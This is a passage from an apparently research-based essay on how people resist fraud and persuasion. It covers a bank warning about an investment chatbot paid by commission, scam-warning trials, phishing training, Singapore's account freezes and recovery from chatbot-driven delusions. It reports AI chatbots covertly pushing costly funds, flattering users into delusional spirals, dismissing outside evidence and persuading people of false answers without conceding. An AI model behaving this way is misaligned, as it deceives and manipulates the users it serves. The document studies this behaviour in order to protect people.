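Messages sometimes backfire, particularly when they concern behaviour. In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, forceful messages against drinking led college students to drink more than milder messages did. They also cite a study in which underage students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. A letter forbidding customers to use a chatbot they like is closer to these cases than to a factual correction.

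Still, the most likely result is that Ines ignores the bank's letter. The failed replications don't rule out subtler harms, such as overconfidence or secrecy, which questions about a single fact can't detect. The bank has good reason to word the letter carefully, but no good reason to keep silent about the commission.

### A better letter to Ines

The bank could send this instead:

> How would you judge this advice? "This fund did well last year, and its fee comes to less than a dollar a day." Even if it sounds reasonable, it leaves out how the fee adds up over time. On $20,000 over twenty years, a fund that charges 1.5 percent a year could leave you with about $11,000 less than a similar fund that charges 0.2 percent. Some apps earn a commission when their chatbot recommends a particular fund, and the chatbot may not mention it. Whoever recommends a fund, you could compare the total fees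 yourself before you buy, or ask an adviser who earns no commission.

The new letter begins with a small test because Sagarin and colleagues found that people resist best after discovering that they can be fooled. The advice in the test is true but incomplete, since a covert chatbot may not lie. The letter says "if it sounded reasonable" and lets Ines conclude for herself that she can be fooled, which is less likely to anger her than calling her a fool.

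The revised warning leaves out the order never to take advice from a chatbot, partly because commands provoke reactance and partly because Ines would have lost the chatbot's good advice along with the bad. It also leaves out the claim that AI can manipulate anyone, which gave her no information about this app and might have made her too proud of resisting or too ready to give in. It includes the commission instead, so she is more likely to resent the seller than the bank, if she resents either. She learns of the commission from a third party before the conversation, which should avoid the pressure that Sah and colleagues found when advisers disclosed their own interests.

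The letter replaces "Stay alert at all times" with a task she can finish before she buys, because frightening messages work better when they recommend a single action. The last sentence explains why the task is worthwhile, following Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about steps that work. She can do the task in either of two ways, as in Shen's experiment. The letter doesn't tell her that the choice is hers, because the evidence for that phrase is weak and it may not help after a gentle message.

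Some evidence supports each change, but nobody has tested the letter as a whole. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that combining several such strategies doesn't always produce the expected effect. The bank also has a credibility problem if it sells its own funds, and Ines may reasonably ask what it earns when she leaves the app.

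## Can people be prepared before a scammer makes contact?

Nobody has tested the letter to Ines, but in September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord posted a similar warning in its online banking portal, aimed at customers over 40. The bank warned that criminals were phoning people and posing as bank staff, tax officials or police, and advised customers to end any call in which someone asked for their login code. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared fraud cases in the six months before and after the message, and between customers above and below the age limit. They found no evidence that the message had reduced fraud.

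The warning was relevant, since 149 of the 247 frauds in the data happened by phone. But many customers may never have read it, and those who did had to remember it when a convincing caller rang. It was also odd for the bank to tell people to distrust callers who claimed to be from the bank. With so few cases, the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

A more targeted campaign did better. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) describes this campaign, which the researchers tested with the US Postal Inspection Service, the agency that investigates mail fraud. The participants were older adults who had recently lost money in mail scams, according to NAPSA (2025), an association for adult protective services. One group received a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer and that others might target them. A second group received the letter and five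 further mailings, two weeks apart, and a third received nothing. For four months, inspectors checked whether the participants' addresses appeared on newly intercepted mail to scammers. The campaign reduced repeat victimisation.

The two campaigns differed in many ways, but the American letter probably worked better partly because it concerned something that had already happened to the reader. Ines has no such reason to open a letter about investment chatbots.

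### A warning call, then a mock scam

Scheibe and colleagues staged a scam in an experiment published in 2014. Elderly volunteers at a call centre run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, phoned 895 people whom the Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some of them about the type of scam that the researchers planned to imitate, warned others about a different type, and asked a control group questions about television.

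In the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer phoned participants two or four weeks later with a mock scam. The assistant told them that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that, for a $279 fee, the assistant's company would help them apply. The researchers had not asked for consent beforehand, so participants had no reason to expect a test.

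The assistant only asked people to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number at once. The researchers sorted the replies into clear acceptance, sceptical acceptance, hesitant refusal and clear refusal.

Both warnings made clear acceptance less common. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while a warning about a different scam mainly led more people to accept with misgivings. That is weaker protection, because someone who accepts a package with misgivings still receives the invoice. A warning about fake prize draws might likewise make Ines hesitate over the expensive fund without stopping her from buying it.

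The same-scam warning worked after two weeks but not after four, while the different-scam warning still worked after four. One possible explanation is that people forget the details of a particular scam sooner than the general lesson that callers can lie. The finding needs repeating, because the researchers divided their participants among three kinds of call and two delays, which left fewer people in each group.

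AARP had run a smaller trial in 2003, in which volunteers reached 119 people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call lists. A warning made them less susceptible to a fraudulent pitch made within the next five days. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), a committee report for the US consumer protection agency, also reports from AARP's work that people who devised their own plan for getting off the phone were less responsive to a later pitch, but that asking people to picture someone in a black ski mask demanding money at the door did not help.

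### Remembering the warning in time

According to Japanese police figures, 70.7 percent of scam victims already knew about the method used on them, but 67.4 percent said the possibility of a scam had not occurred to them at the time. This suggests that many victims had the knowledge and failed to use it. Such knowledge may still help, because the share who knew about the method may be even larger among people who escaped.

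In *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation online with 162 adults. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about psychological phenomena, which they believed was unrelated to the main experiment. In it, half of them read about an invented "black background effect", which claimed that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. All participants then saw a one-minute advertisement for a fictional bottled water, in white letters on black. The researchers asked some participants to read it carefully and made others do sums while it played.

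The warning worked only for the careful readers. Those who received it rated the advertisement's manipulativeness at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't rated it at 4.2. Distracted readers rated it at 4.5 with the warning and 4.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet nearly all the warned participants recognised the invented effect in a test afterwards, so distraction seems to have stopped people from thinking of it while they looked at the advertisement.

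This evidence is tentative. The difference between careful and distracted readers explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and a small pilot study did not find it. The warning was also nonsense, since people can't judge bottled water by a colour scheme. Careful readers who received it still rated the product itself lower, at 2.7 compared with 3.6. Thinking a warning through makes people more likely to apply it, even when it is wrong.

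A warning can fail even when it is close at hand. The FTC committee describes a small study in which people received a leaflet about fake technical support and an ID card holder with another warning on it. Two weeks later, the leaflet made no difference to how they responded to a staged scam. More than half complied, even though the scam required them to enter a number from the back of their ID card.

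Asking people to think about a message in a particular way may not be enough either. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, showed 701 Americans a letter announcing a $500,000 prize, which they could claim by calling an "activation number". The researchers expected people to be safer if they considered the gist of the offer rather than its details, so they asked one group to imagine summarising the letter for friends or family in a sentence or two, and another to concentrate on the details.

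Average willingness to call was 3.5 out of 7 in the gist group and 3.8 in the details group, a difference that could be due to chance. Every group received instructions, so the experiment can't show whether both exercises helped a little or neither did. It also measured only what people said they would do.

More troubling, 43 percent were inclined to call, although only 25 percent thought the letter was genuine. So at least 18 percent were willing to call even though they didn't think the letter was genuine. Perhaps they saw no harm in calling. Ines could similarly recognise that the chatbot is biased and still follow its recommendation, as many shoppers did after learning that a chatbot was promoting certain books.

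### A three-minute lesson and a reminder

The trial closest to Ines's problem was an American one on investment fraud. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 adults to watch a three-minute video, read the same information, or get no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques common in this kind of fraud: promises of exorbitant returns, false expertise, claims that many others had invested, urgency, and gifts that create a sense of obligation.

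Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in several offers. The researchers had adapted the fraudulent offers from real scams and copied the legitimate ones from a large brokerage firm. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got the other version as a reminder, so someone who had watched the video now read the text. Six months after the start, 1,780 people rated the original offers and some new ones.

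| When and what people had received | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offers |
|---|---|---|
| At once: no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| At once: text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| At once: video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Six months: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months: one lesson | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Immediately after the lesson, willingness to invest in the frauds fell by about 40 percent, while interest in the legitimate offer fell much less. After six months, a single lesson no longer had a detectable effect. Among people who also received a reminder, interest in the frauds was 9.5 percent lower than among people who had received no lesson, and interest in the legitimate offers was not detectably lower.

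That is good evidence of discernment, but the protection was weak. Even people who had received the reminder were more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers. The trial also can't show that a reminder works better than a single recent lesson. People in the reminder group had seen the material twice, most recently three months before the final test, while the others had seen it once, six months before. The effect of a single lesson might also have lasted three months.

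Nearly all the benefit of the reminder went to people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. Among the third of participants with the lowest cognitive scores, the text on its own seems to have backfired. Six months later, they rated the chance of losing money to the frauds 5.9 percentage points lower than similar people who had received no lesson. This result comes from a small part of the sample and may not hold elsewhere. The video showed no such pattern. A bank that writes to all its customers should check how the letter affects those who find financial text hard to follow.

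### Why phishing training changes so little

Employers have produced far more data than banks because many of them regularly send their own staff simulated phishing emails. Real phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. The simulated ones are harmless, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of advice.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system UCSD Health over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, then sent out ten different phishing emails. Members of the control group who clicked a link in one of the emails saw only an error page.

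On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. At a hospital of this size, that would mean roughly 330 fewer clicks each time everyone received a phishing email, but an attacker may need only one click. The choice of email mattered much more than the training. In the control group, 1.6 percent clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31 percent on one about holiday policy. The hospital's separate annual security course made no detectable difference, however recently people had taken it.

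Most employees received hardly any training. In a typical round, about 10 percent clicked and so reached the advice page. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and only 24 percent led to a completed lesson, so only two or three employees in every hundred completed one in a typical round. This helps explain why laboratory studies show better results, since their volunteers have set aside time to learn. In one study, people spent 15 minutes on the training.

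The kind of lesson may also matter. Employees who completed an interactive lesson, in which they answered questions about an example email, were 19 percent less likely to click on later phishing emails than those who left it unfinished. With static pages of advice, each additional completed lesson was associated with an 18.5 percent higher chance of clicking. But people can complete several lessons only if they keep clicking on phishing emails, so those who completed more may already have been more prone to clicking. Ho and colleagues reply that this bias should have affected both formats. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people who work through a set of questions may differ from people who press a button at the bottom of a page.

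Other research also casts doubt on training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked phishing links more often than those who did not. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed another phishing test. The main benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

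*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) used statistical models to separate habits from lasting differences between employees. The clicking habit persisted more among employees who engaged with the advice page than among those who dismissed it. The researchers suggest that training without consequences may embolden people. If so, employees might learn that clicking leads only to a helpful page.

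### Practising against an AI scammer

AI can make scams more convincing, so teaching people to look for clumsy wording or other visible flaws may become less useful. Knowing about the danger also may not make people feel able to handle it. In *When awareness is not enough*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 765 Chinese students and found no reliable link between awareness of the threat and confidence in coping with it.

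Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, used AI to give people practice. They randomly assigned 144 older adults in China to four groups. One group chatted with a language model playing a scammer, a second tried to persuade a model playing the victim not to fall for a fraud, and a third read a scam conversation without taking part. These three groups also received a written lesson, and the fourth group received only that lesson.

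People who faced the scammer or helped the victim became better at identifying signs of fraud than those who only read the lesson. The helpers also did better than people who only watched. Advising someone else may work because people have to put the reasons for caution into their own words, as inoculation is supposed to make them do. But the differences between the groups had disappeared by the follow-up. The study also measured only whether people could recognize fraud, and the prize letter experiment showed that recognizing a scam doesn't guarantee refusing it.

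Larger trials have used scripted games and examples. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) recruited 3,000 people in India. One group spent about 15 minutes on a mobile game that simulated scams and explained the tactics after each one. A second group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played an unrelated game. The test mixed scams with genuine offers. Players of the scam game became better at identifying the scams. They were also more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but this faded. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* reports a similar benefit from showing people watered-down imposter scams, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation.

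None of these three studies tested whether people could refuse a caller who used a relative's cloned voice. That would be a much harder test than a written exercise, because the caller could exploit people's fear for the relative.

### From an unwanted call to a chosen chatbot

Scam warnings often start from a recognisable event, such as a call from a stranger or a request for a code. Ines has no such cue because she opens the app and asks the question herself, so she may never think of a warning about unexpected contact. But she has $20,000 at stake and can read at her own pace, which resembles the condition in which the Japanese warning worked. Nobody has tested whether the missing cue matters more than the stakes and the time to read.

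In the experiment by Scheibe and colleagues, the same-scam warning produced clear refusals partly because the researchers knew what the caller would offer. The bank can't predict the chatbot's arguments in the same way, but it can still give specific advice about the purchase, such as its letter's suggestion to compare total fees.

Lessons about fraud may also falsely reassure Ines, because the chatbot can sell her a legal, ordinary-looking fund without promising exorbitant returns or rushing her, the warning signs that Burke and colleagues taught people to notice. A better lesson would give her two plausible funds and ask her to work out which one leaves her with more money.

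Timing is easier to adapt. Because the effect of a lesson fades within months, the bank could send its advice when a customer opens an investment account and again before each annual contribution. It could also use the helper exercise by asking Ines to explain to an imaginary saver why a small fee matters over twenty years.

The bank can't easily reproduce the moment when an employee clicks on a fake email and immediately discovers the mistake. If Ines buys the expensive fund and the market rises, her balance will still grow, and she may conclude that the chatbot advised her well. She would discover the cost only by checking what the cheap fund would have earned.

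## What helps someone who already trusts the scammer?

When a warning reaches someone in the middle of a scam, the scammer can explain it away. In *Mental States*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 victims of online fraud in China, aged 18 to 25. Nine of them saw a warning from the payment platform just before paying, and six skipped it. Some wondered why it had appeared, but two asked the scammer about it, and four came up with an innocent explanation themselves.

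The seventeen interviews help explain these reactions, though they can't show how common the reactions are. Some victims understood the warning but took it for a routine notice or a fault in the platform. Wen and colleagues argue that victims actively build their own account of what is happening. These victims believed they had found a job or an investment, so a warning about scams seemed meant for someone else.

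Strong feelings kept victims believing this account. Some had received a generous payment for a first task and were excited about earning more, while others were panicking about money they had already lost. Scammers hurried them, and some felt drowsy or distracted. Each payment victims made also gave them a reason to defend the previous one. One victim sometimes suspected that the scammer was a liar, but explained, "I had to believe in him." When other people told them it was a scam, victims tended to look for information that supported their choice.

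### Warnings and questions from the bank

If victims ignore warnings that seem to be for someone else, a warning about the payment they are making should work better. Wen and colleagues tested this on Alipay, a Chinese payment platform that already showed a general warning when its software suspected fraud. For two months, randomly chosen users saw one of two new versions instead. Both told users that they might be facing a scam, described a trick and explained why the money could be hard to get back.

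| Warning | How it began | Frauds per 10,000 warnings | Safe payments completed per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | "Beware of Fraud" | 24 | 94.6 |
| New, version A | The transaction is "highly likely to be deceptive" | 13 | 90.4 |
| New, version B | "You may be scammed" | 17 | 90.9 |

Version A reduced fraud by 46 percent and version B by 29 percent. (The paper gives its fraud rates without a unit, but its statistical tests fit only if the rates are percentages. It also reports larger improvements, which don't match those rates.) The new warnings also stopped safe payments, because most of the payments that Alipay's software flagged were harmless. Version A stopped almost 40 safe payments for each fraud it prevented. That may be acceptable if buyers check and then pay, but people who keep seeing false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

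The test recorded payments, so it can't show whether people stopped believing the scammer. Someone who cancels a transfer may go back to the chat and ask for another way to pay.

A bank employee's question is harder to skip than a pop-up, but the scammer can tell the victim what to answer. It should therefore help to ask something the customer can answer only by checking a source the scammer didn't provide. Version B did a little of this by telling buyers to verify the order on the shopping platform before paying. A bank could similarly ask a customer to find the investment firm's phone number without using any link or document from the "broker". The Alipay test compared only written warnings, so it doesn't show how much a conversation with bank staff would add.

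### Delays and trusted contacts

A delay gives the victim time to think and other people time to step in. It should work best against scammers who rely on hurry, and less well against one whom the victim has trusted for months. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a minister's speech to Singapore's parliament, describes a 64-year-old woman in an online relationship with a man who said he worked on an oil rig. She sent him money for about two years, so she had plenty of time to think between payments. Her family and the police told her it was a scam, but the police had to speak to her several times before she believed it. By then she had lost about S$400,000.

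Singapore's banks also offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. It protects people best if they use it before they meet a scammer. It doesn't end the conversation, so the scammer can still try to talk the customer into releasing the money.

A trusted contact is someone the victim already relies on who can watch for suspicious payments. Sun gave the example of a victim who rejects the police's advice but agrees to let a sibling monitor transfers through a joint account, so the sibling can advise against further payments. This could change the victim's mind as well as prevent a loss, because the doubts come from someone the victim trusts. But the victim has to agree to it, so it suits people who already have some doubts better than those who think their family is against them.

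### Letters and visits from the police

Under Project Sunbird, police and consumer officials in Western Australia used financial records to find people sending money to five West African countries, and wrote to warn them that they might be dealing with a scammer. *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (Cross, 2016) reports that about 72 percent of people stopped sending money after the first letter. Half of those who received a second letter also stopped. Scamwatch reports that when Australia's national consumer regulator sent almost 1,500 similar letters in another part of the country, about 60 percent of recipients stopped sending money for at least six weeks. It cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions.

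These figures probably exaggerate the letters' effect. There was no comparison group, and some people would have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or discovered the fraud themselves. Cross, who supports the project, points out that it tracked transfers to only five countries for three months. Scammers were already asking victims to use Australian bank accounts or prepaid cards, and the figures would not include those payments. The total people sent to romance and investment frauds fell by 26 percent in 2015, much less than the 72 percent might suggest, though a few victims with very large losses can distort such totals.

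The trial of American mailings to victims of postal scams is stronger evidence that a letter can help, because it had a comparison group. Like Sunbird, though, it measured what people sent rather than what they believed.

Some people need more than a letter. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* reports that detectives planned to visit 20 people in one town who had received Sunbird letters and had sent a total of $76,684 to Africa. A visitor can answer objections and come back, as the scammer does. In Singapore, a 33-year-old man put S$200,000 into a fake investment recommended by a supposed girlfriend. He tried to borrow from his parents to invest more even after banks and police had spoken to him, and it took repeated contact to convince him.

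### Freezing the victim's accounts

A bank can't easily protect customers who want to pay. In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8 percent of scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Since July 2025, the country's Protection from Scams Act has allowed the police to order banks to stop a person's transactions if the police have reason to believe the person will send money to a scammer.

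The police may issue a restriction order only as a last resort. Sun explained that the order gives the police time to convince the victim that it is a scam, with help from relatives and perhaps a counsellor. Under the order, the victim can still apply for money to live on, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order lasts up to 30 days and the police can extend it five times, but it must end after 180 days, even if the victim is still likely to pay the scammer.

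By 15 February 2026, the police had issued 12 restriction orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had run for the maximum period, and the police had lifted one because they no longer considered the person at risk. These numbers are far too small to show how often a freeze gives people time to change their minds.

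The first order, in July 2025, concerned a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she had sent about S$600,000 over several years to a scammer who used AI for video calls. When her family tried to intervene, she became upset and refused to show them her chats. She tried to send money from relatives' accounts as well as her own, and was planning to sell her apartment.

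Her daughters called the order the best thing that had happened to the family, because it saved what was left of their money. But in late March 2026, long enough afterward for an order to have run its full course, she still didn't believe it had been a scam. Doctors had diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025, so she may have needed treatment more than evidence, and other victims may react differently. Her case shows that a freeze can prevent losses for months without changing a person's mind or making the family's life easy. One daughter said she stayed on constant alert even after hand surgery.

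A freeze can also hurt the person it protects. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, the opposition politician warned that victims of romance scams might be devastated when they could no longer help someone they loved. She wanted the police to consult a social worker before issuing an order, and victims to receive counselling. A determined victim may look for another way to pay. During the same debate, Sun acknowledged that scammers could turn to cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance firms and electronic wallets.

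### What relatives can say

Directly contradicting a victim may not work, though relatives often want to prove that the scammer is lying. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a study of false beliefs that grow during conversations with chatbots, notes that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Most scam victims aren't delusional, but those in the Chinese interviews also stuck to their choice when others challenged it.

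Advice should also avoid humiliating the victim. Cross lists shame among the reasons people don't report fraud, and explains that so many fall for it because the offenders are skilled. A relative could do the same by saying "These people are very good at this" instead of "How could you be so stupid?" Insults and orders can also provoke reactance.

The Singaporean cases suggest that relatives should expect to have the conversation more than once and should involve someone the victim trusts. It may help to ask the victim to make one small check, such as calling a company on its official number, before asking them to admit that a two-year relationship was false. This advice is tentative because it draws on police casework and research on other kinds of messages, neither of which compares what different relatives said to similar victims.

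Ines's brother has already insulted her about the app. He could apologise and ask to work out the fees with her before she moves her emergency savings. She wouldn't have to give up the chatbot or admit that it had misled her. A police order couldn't stop her from buying the expensive fund, because the fund is legal, so his best chance is to regain her trust before she buys it.

### When the trusted party is a chatbot

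People can become deeply attached to a chatbot that never asks for money or pretends to be human, so there may be no payment to block or false identity to expose. In the most serious cases, which researchers call delusional spirals, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief over weeks of conversation.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered such harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement. All 19 users had come to treat the chatbot as a person, and 15 had expressed romantic interest in it.

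Some users asked the chatbot about outside warnings, which is like asking the scammer about the bank's warning. One gave it articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral. Some had rejected their families' concerns, and one had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

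Making the chatbot truthful or warning users that it flatters them may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tested both measures in a simulation. A truthful chatbot caused fewer delusional spirals but did not eliminate them. As IBTimes UK's *Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?* explains, it could still mislead users by focusing on facts that supported their original idea. Simulated users who knew about the flattery often spiralled too. Real people may behave differently, but the result fits the interviews with fraud victims, who could understand a warning and still not apply it to themselves.

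Checking a claim with someone else can help a person who already trusts the AI. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent three weeks believing ChatGPT's claim that he had invented mathematics that could break codes and threaten global security. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he contacted the authorities in Canada and the United States, and began to doubt the claim when nobody replied. He then asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually told him the claims weren't possible. Brooks could do this because his belief depended on a claim that someone else could check. But a second chatbot isn't a dependable check, since Peoria Public Radio (2026) reports that other users have had unsettling experiences with Gemini.

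Such a check is less useful to someone who is attached to a chatbot and already knows it's a chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion. This user knew it wasn't human, but grieved when an update made it colder and more distant, and then left altogether.

**Cutting off access.** The update broke contact, but the user experienced it as rejection. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) warns that sudden restrictions can make young people feel that a companion has died. It argues that leaving is more constructive when users keep some control over it, and advises designers to avoid blunt commands. Freezing a scam victim's account also takes away control, but it keeps money from a criminal without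 ending the relationship. Cutting off a companion does end the relationship, and the person may have little else to turn to.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Users reported that cutting down or quitting had helped in 13 cases and failed in 15, and one user had repeatedly deleted their account but couldn't stop. Companies can make leaving harder. When users tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared".

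Substitutes seemed to work better, but the right one depended on what the person got from the chatbot. Among people absorbed in fictional role-play, activities such as writing, drawing or hobbies helped in 18 of 19 accounts. Four people attached to a chatbot companion reported trying to spend more time with other people, and it helped all of them. It helped none of the three role-players who tried it. These people chose what to try and whether to write about it, so the substitutes would need to be tested before we could say they work.

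Someone who already trusts the chatbot can join a support group such as the Human Line Project, which brings together people who have been through a spiral and their relatives. Brooks is one of its moderators, and it had close to 200 members when Futurism reported on it. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, members are available online day and night, so anyone tempted to return to the chatbot can talk to a person instead. The group also holds four video meetings a week.

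The group doesn't claim to provide therapy. It may be better at preventing a relapse than at ending a spiral, because someone who still believes the chatbot has little reason to join. News stories may reach such people sooner. CBS News describes a man named Nicholls who learned about Brooks from a television report after spending six months on an idea that ChatGPT had encouraged and withdrawing from his family. A stranger's similar story can be as specific as the new Alipay warnings without accusing the viewer of anything.

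There is still little evidence on recovery. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from users and people close to them. Only eight mentioned recovery, but the survey didn't ask about it systematically, so this isn't a recovery rate. Relatives, partners and friends were much more likely than users to describe a loss of insight, meaning the user couldn't see that something was wrong. This may be partly because they reported more serious cases, but it also suggests that others may notice the problem first.

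Four of the reports described a death by suicide, so someone who seems to be in danger or losing touch with reality needs professional help, not just conversation with relatives. Moore and colleagues found that many users went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, which suggests that giving them a crisis line number is not always enough. They propose testing whether trained human responders could join the chat.

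Many people will keep using chatbots after a spiral, if only for work. One person interviewed by Yang and colleagues refused to stop because chatbots made them "too productive". A compromise of using chatbots only for practical tasks may be hard to maintain, since several people in the study had started with such tasks and drifted into using chatbots for emotional support or role-play.

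## Should a user argue back, leave, or ask someone else?

Ines has read the bank's letter and opened the app anyway. The chatbot recommends the expensive fund, and she has doubts. She could tell it why she disagrees, close the app or ring her brother. Researchers have mostly studied what people should learn before such a conversation, so they know less about what people should do during one.

### What people do and what works

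*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) sorts the ways people resist into four groups. People can avoid a message, for example by crossing the street to escape a salesperson. They can contest it by attacking its arguments, its source or its tactics. They can process it in a biased way, perhaps by deciding that hidden commissions are a problem for other savers. Or they can strengthen their own position without answering the message.

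Counterarguing belongs to the second group and bolstering to the last. Ines is counterarguing if she replies that one good year predicts little, and bolstering if she ignores the point and reminds herself why she likes low fees.

Ines can leave the conversation after any reply, so avoidance stays available for as long as she is talking. Fransen and colleagues say avoidance has to happen before the message arrives, but that is true of an advertisement rather than a conversation.

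People don't always use the strategies they expect to use, or choose the ones that work. Jacks and Cameron (2003) asked people how they would defend their views on abortion or the death penalty. Most expected to counterargue or bolster, and few expected to discredit the source or get upset. But when people received a message about the death penalty, discrediting the source and getting upset were common. Counterarguing protected people best. Bolstering was popular, but people who did it resisted no better than those who didn't.

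These people chose their own strategies, so those who counterargued may simply have known more about the death penalty. Valli and Nai (2022) add that counterarguing works best when people are motivated and able to think the message through. Ines is motivated, but after forty minutes of replies she may no longer be able to think carefully about them.

### Why people argue less with an AI

If counterarguing protects people, it matters whether they argue back when their partner is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was another participant and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases and always argued against the participant's initial view, so any difference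 between the groups had to come from what people believed about their partner.

Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine, so they don't rehearse the reasons for their own view.

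Further experiments support this account. Participants argued with the AI more when the researchers told them it could be persuaded, and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when people read a message they couldn't answer, as expected if the advantage depends on who argues back.

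Other studies agree only in part. Reason, an American magazine, describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But these people were guessing, and some may have guessed "AI" because the arguments impressed them. Stanford University (2025) reports a study by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more open to an opposing message when told it comes from an AI, because they consider an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That is a different explanation, and it would give even a one-way message from an AI an advantage.

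*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that found no such advantage. A chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether they thought it was a machine or a person. The results may differ because a single fact can refute a conspiracy theory, while a debate about exercise is largely a matter of taste, so each side's effort matters a lot.

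Telling users that they can change a chatbot's mind would usually be false if the chatbot is a persistent persuader. Tomaino's results might seem to support telling them this, because it would make them argue more.

### Arguing with something that doesn't give in

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared language models with human persuaders who argued for the true or the false answer to a question. The models conceded in 12 of 677 conversations (about 2 percent), and the humans in 17 of 178 (about 10 percent).

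The models also persuaded people in 71 percent of the conversations where they argued for a false answer, compared with 34 percent for human persuaders. Part of that gap arose because the people who faced a model had been less sure of their first answers. In the first round, where confidence was similar, the figures were 60 and 43 percent, and the human figure comes from fewer than 56 conversations.

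Even a chatbot that isn't selling anything may keep defending its answer when a user argues back. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the more strongly its replies defended the original answer. If Ines plans to argue until the chatbot admits that the fee is too high, she will probably get tired and stop before it does.

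Arguing and losing could leave Ines worse off than not arguing. In *When Resistance Is Futile* (2004), Derek Rucker and Richard Petty reported that people who tried and failed to find fault with a strong advertisement became more certain of their new, favourable opinion than people who read it without trying to criticise it. Those who tried apparently reasoned that they had looked for flaws and found none. Ines might reach the same conclusion about the expensive fund after the chatbot has answered her sixth objection. Failure would presumably be more common against a chatbot that replies to each criticism than against the fixed text Rucker and Petty used.

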